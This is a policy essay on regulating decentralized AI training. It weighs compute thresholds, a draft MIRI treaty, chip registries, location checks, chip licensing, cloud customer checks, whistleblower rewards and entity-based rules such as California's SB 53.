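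Treating a threshold as a filter explains why it can be useful even though some dangerous models fall below it. This defense is weaker when developers exceed the threshold and hide it, because a regulator can only select from the models it knows about. Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to get around, since with any given training method, less compute produces a less capable model. That argument applies to developers who train less to stay under the limit, but not to those who split a training run across sites and conceal the total.

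Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for companies with employees, investors and customers, but less so for an open network, which may have nobody responsible for reporting. The argument will also weaken as efficiency gains make capable models cheaper. Transformer also points out that without some threshold, governments would have to demand expensive safety tests of every new model, which would hurt startups most.

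### An invented example

Simple arithmetic, here with invented numbers, can show when an avoidable rule is worth having. Suppose 20 developers each plan to train one model above a threshold this year. An untested model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The rule requires tests and repairs that cost $5 million per model and reduce the chance to 0.4 percent.

A developer could avoid the rule by spreading its training across eight sites. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the lost efficiency would add about $70 million to the cost of a $140 million run of 10^26 operations. No developer would spend that much just to save $5 million, so those who avoid the rule would have more at stake, such as a company that expects its model to fail the tests.

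| Assumption about the two avoiders | Expected harm without the rule | Expected harm with the rule | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As risky as the others (1%) | $2.00 billion | $0.92 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Ten times as risky (10%) | $3.80 billion | $2.72 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Hiding raises their risk from 1% to 6% | $2.00 billion | $1.92 billion | $0.08 billion |

The 18 developers who comply spend $90 million in total. If the avoiders are as risky as everyone else, the rule prevents harm worth 12 times that amount. If they are ten times as risky, the rule still prevents the same amount of harm, because the avoiders would have trained the same models without it. They would then account for most of the harm that remains, and a critic could fairly say that the rule misses the worst developers.

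The rule becomes a bad bargain only if hiding makes the avoiders much more dangerous. In general,

net benefit = *C* × (*t* × *D* − *k*) − *A* × *h* × *D*,

where *C* developers comply and *A* avoid the rule, *t* is the drop in risk from testing, *h* is the rise in risk from hiding, *D* is the damage from a disaster and *k* is the cost of complying. With these numbers, the benefit disappears when *h* reaches about 5 percentage points. Even if 18 developers avoided the rule and only two complied, it would prevent $120 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million, provided that hiding added no risk. The regulator's own budget might then tip the balance.

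Avoidance alone doesn't make this rule worthless. A critic would have to show either that the rule backfires substantially or that the tests don't work. If testing and repairs didn't reduce the risk, the rule would waste money even if all 20 developers complied. Whether the requirements work is a serious question for laws like SB 53, which mainly require disclosure and may reduce risk much less than the example assumes.

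### The war on drugs

Ball compares attempts to control AI with the war on drugs, in effect arguing that driving development into hiding will make things worse. Powerful models, like drugs, are in great demand, and shutting down one supplier does not reduce that demand. Hidden development could also be more dangerous than open development, because outside experts could not test the models and employees might be afraid to report problems.

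Drug laws ban a product, while most compute thresholds require paperwork and tests for a product that remains legal. A company that crosses 10^26 operations in California, for example, can publish its safety procedures and keep selling its model. It would also be hard to sell a secret model to millions of customers. These reasons to comply are weaker for a criminal group or a government that wants a model only for its own use.

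Ball's warning is a stronger argument against bans than against reporting, because the comparison fits better as the rules get stricter. The proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that was refused could be left with a very expensive model it was not allowed to sell, and others might hide their training runs to avoid that. The international halt that MIRI favors would be even closer to prohibition.

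### Splitting bank deposits

The term "compute structuring" comes from banking, which offers a more encouraging comparison. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. When customers split up deposits to stay under that amount, the government kept the reporting rule, made such splitting a crime, and required banks to add up a customer's cash transactions on the same day. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions similar suggestions for AI, including monitoring compute use below a threshold for signs of splitting or outsourcing.

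A training run should be harder to split than a deposit in one respect. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, and the accounts don't need to be connected. The parts of a pretraining run have to exchange data, which leaves traces and makes the run less efficient. But banks already have to identify their customers, while American cloud companies have no equivalent general duty, and a developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company.

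The comparison also breaks down because developers have lawful ways to stay under a compute threshold without giving up much ability. Someone who deposits less money has less money in the bank, but a developer who uses less training compute may still get an equally capable model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate what several methods can save:

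- Building on an existing model, for example by training a new model on its outputs, can cut training compute up to about tenfold.
- Enlarging an existing model instead of starting from nothing saves 20 to 76 percent.
- Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can make up for a cut of about 100-fold in training compute.

By the last estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. Each answer would be far more expensive, so the model would be hard to offer to the public, but the expense might not matter to someone who needs only a few very good answers.

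Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for these savings when calculating whether a model crosses the threshold. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who complains that thresholds encourage companies to get under the limit without making their models safer. None of these methods requires secrecy or scattered hardware, so a company that found a threshold burdensome would probably try them long before it tried to hide a training run.

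### When one model is enough

The sceptics' best argument is that a government that misses one AI model might allow serious damage, whereas a bank that misses one split deposit has usually done little. The invented example put a price on each disaster and added the prices together. That calculation is wrong if a single uncontrolled model can cause a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, because two avoiders may then be enough to make everyone else's compliance irrelevant.

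With the same 20 developers, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe this year is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent without the rule, and

1 − (0.996^18 × 0.99^2) ≈ 9 percent with it.

The table repeats the calculation for more dangerous avoiders.

| Chance that each avoider's model causes a catastrophe | Total chance without the rule | Total chance with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 9% |
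| 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

If the avoiders are no worse than the others, the rule halves the chance of catastrophe, even though a single model would be enough to cause one. If every year were the same, the chance of a catastrophe would pass 50 percent after about seven and a half years instead of three and a half. Partial compliance makes practically no difference only when an avoider's model is almost certain to be catastrophic. So the objection works only if an avoider's model probably would cause a catastrophe, not just if it could.

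That may be true, since people who want a model in order to do harm have a strong reason to avoid the rules, but repeal would still be an odd response. A reader who replied to Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional had a similar worry, that asking developers to comply and hoping they do may not be enough. The reader concluded that governments should keep dangerous models in as few hands as possible for as long as possible, while the world prepares by investing in things like cybersecurity. The reader thought compute was the best place to enforce this, because shutting off a company's data center is better than jailing its employees. On this view, decentralized training is a problem because it weakens a tool that governments need.

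The objection would support repeal only if the rule made a catastrophe more likely. The rule could do that by giving governments a false sense of security that led them to neglect other defenses, or by slowing careful developers so much that a careless one overtook them. Open networks are about two years behind the leading companies by Ho and colleagues' formula, so a few weeks of testing would hardly narrow the gap. But a secretive company could be much closer, and a long approval process might let it take the lead.

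### Whether compute measures the right thing

Another objection would stand even if every developer obeyed the rules and trained in a single building. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is a poor measure of risk in the first place. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, makes several complaints:

- Better data and training methods let small models beat much larger ones.
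- Researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.
- Governments never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.
- The laws leave so much unclear about how to count operations that developers can manipulate the total.

One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Like Ball's GPT-4 example, this compares parameters instead of compute, and BLOOM was also about two years older. The example is good evidence that methods improve, but weaker evidence that compute makes little difference among models built at the same time. Transformer replied in 2024 that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

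Hooker has a stronger argument when she says that known harms appear far below the thresholds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but these problems appear well before training reaches 10^25 operations. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer based on her essay, adds that thresholds could draw safety staff and money away from harms that AI already causes. Defenders of thresholds mostly worry about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which they expect to see first in the most advanced models.

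Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for, although they agree that compute is a crude measure. Both sides want regulators to use other measures as well, and they disagree mainly about where to start. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a set percentage of new models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk.

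A threshold that adjusted itself would keep the number of regulated models manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10^26. But developers would find it harder to tell before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what everyone else released that year. A model with a dangerous ability could also drop out of the regulated group as the field advanced, without becoming any safer. An index based on performance has a different drawback, since nobody can test a model until it exists. Heim and Koessler think a first filter has to rely on something developers can measure easily and early, which for now means compute.

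If Hooker is right that compute is a poor guide to danger, some of the most dangerous models will never be among the 20 in the invented example, and the government will spend its time testing the wrong ones. That is a bigger problem than avoidance, because the two avoiders did not reduce the benefit of testing the other 18 models. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models suggests that Hooker was at least right to distrust a fixed number.

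## The case for acting before the methods mature

Some governance researchers accept much of the futility argument as a forecast and draw the opposite conclusion from it. If control through compute gets harder every year, they say, governments should use it while a few companies still own most of the chips and employ most of the experts. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the fullest case. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. The argument has roughly five premises:

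1. Governments may one day want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI.
2. They could do it now, because the chips and the expertise are concentrated.
3. It gets harder each year, as chips spread, training takes less compute and developers learn to scatter it.
4. Much of this loss is permanent, and nobody can tell in advance when it has gone too far.
5. Keeping the option open costs much less than losing it.

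The third premise rests on much the same evidence as the first three steps of the futility argument, but the two sides disagree about what follows. A rule that will stop working in five years can still be useful until then, and governments might use that time to slow the changes that would defeat it.

The fourth premise is the reason to act early. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments this ability and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 chips or more, but a handful could run it, so governments would have to watch far more hardware. Ordering the developer to delete it might not help, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copy survives.

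Delay also makes it harder to find hidden hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. The later the agreement begins, the more chips they would have to look for.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what governments do. Barnett recommends that they immediately find out where the chips are, keep the supply chain concentrated, fund research on monitoring, make companies report what their models can do, and start talking to China. These steps impose a fairly small burden, and none of them stops anyone from training a model. The regime they prepare for would impose a much larger one.

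### A treaty with much lower limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out such a regime in fifteen draft articles. Barnett is one of the four authors, all from MIRI. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members would:

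- ban pretraining runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23
- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24
- move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site within 120 days
- restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including decentralized methods that would allow training outside the monitored sites

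People could keep using existing models. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centers.

The costs below use the earlier rental price of two dollars per chip-hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | Approximate cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | $14,000 |
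| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | EU: testing and reporting duties | $14 million |
| 10^26 | California: disclosure duties | $140 million |

All four internet pretraining runs compared earlier, from Pluralis-8B to Covenant-72B, would have needed approval. The Covenant contributors would also have had to move their servers to monitored sites, since eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s.

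The treaty's limits are much lower than those in law mainly because they have a different purpose. A developer who crosses California's threshold has to publish documents, so lawmakers could set it near the frontier and accept some misses. The treaty is supposed to prevent the first dangerous model from being built, so its ban has to start safely below the amount of compute that could produce one, and nobody knows what that amount is. Scher and colleagues chose a figure somewhat below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. They expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of 2025, and wanted some margin in case methods improved.

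The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed would reach the ban in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

They would reach 10^22 in about a week. An even lower cluster limit would affect more ordinary owners and be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think sites with fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. Rahman also recommended limiting memory and keeping a register of chips, because distributed training could get around the cluster limit.

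Supporters of such treaties disagree widely about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a set amount of compute, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The highest would still allow a training run with twice the compute of Grok 4's.

### Why the treaty restricts research

Without the restrictions on research, the other limits would soon fail. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^24 after

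log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could train it in another two. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the wait would be 2.6 years instead of 4.2. Limiting compute does little to prevent this. The analysis in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms.

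The draft treaty is already showing its age. Its authors proposed 10^24 in late 2025. To hold developers to the same ability a year later, the ban would have to start at roughly 2 to 3 × 10^23 operations, which is less than the Covenant run used. (The Covenant contributors got less out of their compute than a leading company would have.)

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research rules because so few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, whom officials could interview regularly. But Google, Pluralis and the Covenant team have already published their training methods, so a ban on decentralized training research may be too late to keep the main ideas secret. It could still discourage investors from paying for the engineering.

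### Objections to acting early

One objection is that the treaty would burden universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many. Owners of larger clusters would still own their chips but use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. The treaty's technical body could also exempt safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

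This is reassuring for people with gaming computers but less so for researchers. A university might own a few hundred chips, by Ball's estimate in Hyperdimensional, and even that would be well over the limit. Anyone planning a $14,000 experiment would have to submit all the code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Companies with compliance departments could manage this much more easily than a doctoral student.

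Surveillance is a more serious worry. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse a system that centralizes chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They answer that having no treaty is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could then end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is both likely and fairly close. For anyone who doubts this, the treaty would mean a definite loss of privacy in return for protection from a danger they don't expect.

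Critics also object to setting rules before anyone understands the risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want a higher bar for rules based on predicted harm, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

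Barnett thinks uncertainty is a reason to act sooner, since governments may recognize the point of no return only after passing it. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body revise the numbers. Its director could tighten them immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but either the United States or China could veto any loosening. If the original numbers turned out to be far too strict, they might therefore stay that way for a long time.

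The treaty also needs American and Chinese consent, which neither country looked likely to give when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Barnett notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but thinks leaders will agree to something similar for AI only if they believe they are racing toward a catastrophe.

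By then it may be too late, because an event alarming enough to change their minds might involve the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent. This is a good reason to take Barnett's less demanding steps first. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and shared information about large data centers, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

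### Using the time to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for using the same few years differently in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes between rules aimed at the frontier and rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The best models get more expensive to build, so rules for their developers can remain practical. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so governments that want to contain it have to watch more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone who had one.

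Sastry and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2024 between relative and absolute capabilities. Toner adds a plan for the second kind. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know what is coming and can prepare. They could help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that controlling development becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that societies should learn to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses.

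The plan depends on how long the buffer lasts. By Ho and colleagues' formula, open networks are about two years behind the leading companies. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can download, because ordinary companies release strong open models too. For now, those companies shorten the buffer much more than decentralized training does. A few months might be enough to fix the most important software, but hardly enough to develop a new vaccine.

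Toner still supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer, and she thinks chip export controls are realistic if the goal is to limit how many developers can reach the frontier. She admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly, and that it may not help against AI systems that escape human control. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, so a government could sensibly prepare for misuse while keeping the option of a treaty open.

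The two approaches conflict over misuse. Scher and colleagues expect that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be too hard to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get without restricting AI. They concede that American government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work this requires. That is a real weakness, because the defenses won't protect anyone without funding, so they, like a treaty, depend on governments to act.

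In October 2024, Ball advised policymakers to treat AI as "a discovery about nature" and to assume by default that they do not control it. He wanted them to build the institutions, laws and technical skills needed to keep order in a world that has AI, and to learn to use it well themselves. He doesn't say which institutions, so his program is hard to compare with a detailed treaty. His approach would still need a way to find out what the largest developers are building, and he accepted compute thresholds as a temporary way to do that.

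### What an open model adds

How urgently governments need to deal with decentralized training also depends on what people can do with the resulting models. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging these models by their *marginal risk*, the risk an open model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed this test in 2024. If decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and defenses improve enough, Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene.

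Covenant-72B is easy to justify because it is about as capable as a model Meta released in 2023. A network that nobody could shut down would be harder to justify, even if its model were no more capable than others.

The test has to be repeated as the comparison changes. Ten models in a row might each add very little to the one before but together add a lot. The result would also change if the companies that now publish strong open models began keeping their new models private, a possibility Kryś and colleagues raise. A decentralized network that kept releasing its models would then give people something they could not get elsewhere.

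## Rules on chips, cloud customers and companies

A training run is hard to regulate because it is temporary. It may be spread across a dozen cities and finish before any official hears of it. Chips, customer accounts and companies last longer, so governance researchers have looked for ways to regulate those instead. A rule on individual chips applies whether a chip is housed with 30,000 others or alone in an office, and a rule on a company applies wherever the company trains.

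Many of these measures began as ways to catch smugglers or verify a treaty. Most don't depend on spotting a large data center, so they could still be useful when training is decentralized. How much they help depends on whether the developer is a large company, someone hiding a run, or an open network.

### Registering chips

The simplest proposal is a chip registry, a database of who owns each advanced AI chip and where the owner keeps it. The manufacturer would enter a chip's serial number at the first sale, and owners would then report any resale, move or breakdown. A few firms design nearly all such chips, so a government could register almost every new one from the start.

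Inspectors could check the register without counting everything. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips, but 500 of them (5 percent) are no longer there. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips. The number depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so large data centers are easy to audit. Scattered chips are harder to audit. If the company kept its 10,000 chips at 500 sites with 20 chips each, inspectors would have to visit more than 50 sites to check a random sample of 60.

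No government is known to keep such a register for all AI chips. Outside researchers have had to estimate who owns the chips, and they could not trace about a fifth of the world's stock. A register would be most useful against a hidden developer, because someone would have to explain where the missing chips went. It would be much less useful against an open network. Each contributor to the Covenant run could have registered its eight B200s honestly without the register showing that they were training a model together.

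### Checking where a chip is

Owners can make mistakes in a register, or lie. A location check gives inspectors evidence from the chip itself, using the time a signal takes to reach it and come back:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

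Signals in glass fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km.

This is an upper limit, and the chip is probably a good deal closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could just mean the network is busy. If a server in Singapore got a reply within 10 milliseconds, that could rule out China, because even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers away and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

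Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even tiny delays matter. Except near a border, 20-mile accuracy is enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is what enforcing export controls requires. It isn't enough to tell whether a thousand chips share one building or are spread across a city.

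Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which uses signal delay along with data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. It gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS, the export-control agency, uses the tool's records in its audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power.

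The announcement is a notable change because the chip industry had argued that such checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports tracking, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, but Nvidia can hardly call the tool infeasible when it is about to require its customers to use it.

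### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and by early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The defense bill's text, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December, includes chip-tracking requirements, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The act is not yet law, but its chances look good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

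The Chip Security Act may require less than the word "tracking" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip, but it could also be "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce would choose the mechanism, but could require only techniques that were feasible on the day the act became law, which seems to rule out anything that needs a new chip design.

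Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, as they should be if inspectors are to find anything. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though Commerce could still make the visits unannounced.

The act applies to exports, so it would not affect a developer who trains on chips bought and used in the United States. Abroad, it would cover anyone who uses covered chips, including large companies, hidden developers and contributors to open networks, but the government would learn only where those chips are.

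### Licenses that chips must renew

A more ambitious proposal would let a chip work only while it holds a valid license. Each license would allow a set number of operations, which a meter on the chip would count. Once they were used up, the chip would stop until its owner got a new license, signed with a secret key that the licensing authority controls.

An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need 100,000 such allowances, whether the chips were in one data center or many. However, a meter counts only its own chip's operations, so the authority would also have to know which allowances belonged to the same run. Without that information, 29,000 chips that renew every month would look much the same whether they were training one model or serving thousands of unrelated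 customers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build the meter:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each check the license | No single protective casing covers them all |
| One guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure watches everything that enters and leaves the chip | A single point of failure, and it may slow the chip down |
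| Existing counters | Software reads the performance counters that H100s already have | Engineers designed the counters for debugging, so they offer the least protection |

The small blocks would take up little space on the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about half a percent.

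Time is a bigger problem, because nobody has published a working prototype. According to one estimate cited in the survey, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and it would take four more years to spread widely enough to be useful. If they started in January 2027, licensing would arrive between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Even if open networks grew only as slowly as they have recently, they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in early 2032. So licensing could well come too late for the first such run, although existing counters might offer something weaker sooner.

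Licensing is nevertheless the only measure here that directly addresses Long's "No-Off Problem". If a dangerous model were running on thousands of machines with nobody in charge, the authority could refuse to renew their licenses, and the machines would stop one after another without a court having to find an organizer. This would work only on chips with the mechanism built in, and only if the authority could tell which chips were taking part.

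That power is also the main reason to be wary of licensing, because whoever held the signing keys could switch off a large share of the world's computing, including machines not used for training. A fault in the licensing system could do the same by accident. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers, and its recent support for location checks does not commit it to licensing. Foster still plans to go further than the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America reports that he will introduce a bill in the new year to require licenses for operating advanced chips, verified before a chip can connect.

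### Checking cloud customers

Cloud companies could apply some rules much sooner, by monitoring customers through the billing records they already keep. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this monitoring as ready to use, and identity checks as achievable in the near term. A full identity check would cover who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the hardware for.

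The provider could then keep a running total for each customer and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. It wouldn't need to read the customer's code or data. On H100s, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If a warning were set at 1 percent of that, or 690,000 chip-hours, a customer renting 1,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

The United States has no general duty of this kind, but its export law now contains a narrower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits how much computing power overseas data centers may supply to Chinese companies and requires "robust due diligence" on customers. Data centers and chip exporters have to check direct and indirect ownership, so a local subsidiary with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving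 its chips also needs a license if it exceeds the limit.

Providers also need some idea of what the customer is doing, because the license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop. A provider can't tell from identity and chip-hours alone whether a customer qualifies. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the way the rule adds up several sites as one of the main points for companies to raise.

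Nvidia now requires neoclouds to say who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before they receive any chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

If the report is right, Nvidia may have customer lists from many neoclouds and could notice the same name on several of them. Seferis and Fist wanted competing cloud companies to share records for a similar reason, so that somebody would notice a customer dividing a run among them. But Nvidia has no public duty to look, and it collects the lists partly to decide who gets scarce chips. The largest cloud companies may not have to provide such lists. It would be odd for a government to rely on a private company's sales process for this, but so far there is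 no public equivalent.

Customer checks cover a developer who trains in secret on rented hardware, but not one who owns the hardware. They do little about open networks, because each contributor places only a modest order.

### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Informants can tell a regulator what a chip is being used for, which none of the measures discussed so far can do reliably. They can also reveal hardware the regulator didn't know existed. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would allow people who report violations of the chip export controls to receive between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. American financial regulators already run a similar program.

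The bill does not appear to have become law, and it is not one of the three chip measures in the defense bill. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some arithmetic shows why a reward could make a large difference to a scattered operation. Suppose that 50 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

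1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent.

If a reward raised each person's chance to 3 percent, the overall chance would rise to 78 percent. If only five people knew the secret, the same reward would raise the overall chance from 5 to 14 percent. So rewards work best against runs that need many installers and technicians, as a run over many hidden sites would. These numbers are invented. People in the same organization also tend to share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are less independent than in the formula.

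California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but does not pay them. If employees who work on serious risks report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, frontier developers may not punish them for it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections suit a large company but wouldn't help much with an open network, whose contributors are not employees and whose plans are usually public anyway. Rewards set as a percentage of the fine wouldn't help either if there is nobody to fine.

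Inspectors can follow up reports or visit sites unprompted. Stanciuc says Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are still there. Government inspections work better with a register and location checks, because the inspector then knows which building to visit and how many chips to expect. None of the three exists yet for chips inside the United States. An inspector who finds the chips may still need records or interviews to learn what they have been computing.

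### Rules that attach to companies

Dean Ball, who predicted in Hyperdimensional that compute thresholds would fall, later helped develop an alternative. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. The rules would apply to a company based on its own characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They could cover how it conducts that research, protects its models from theft and uses them internally, however much compute any one model took.

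Spending is harder to spread across sites than hardware, because a company's accounts already combine what it spends at each one. A rule based on spending also avoids the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed, because Anthropic is a very large developer even if most of its new models stay below 10^26 operations.

SB 53 combines the two approaches. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test therefore applies only to developers that already meet the compute test. The table applies the law to five invented developers and compares it with a rule based only on spending.

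| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Rich company with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $8 billion | None | Covered |
| Startup without a product | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
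| Open network | 1.1 × 10^26 | None | $400 million | Basic duties, if anyone counts as the developer | Not covered |
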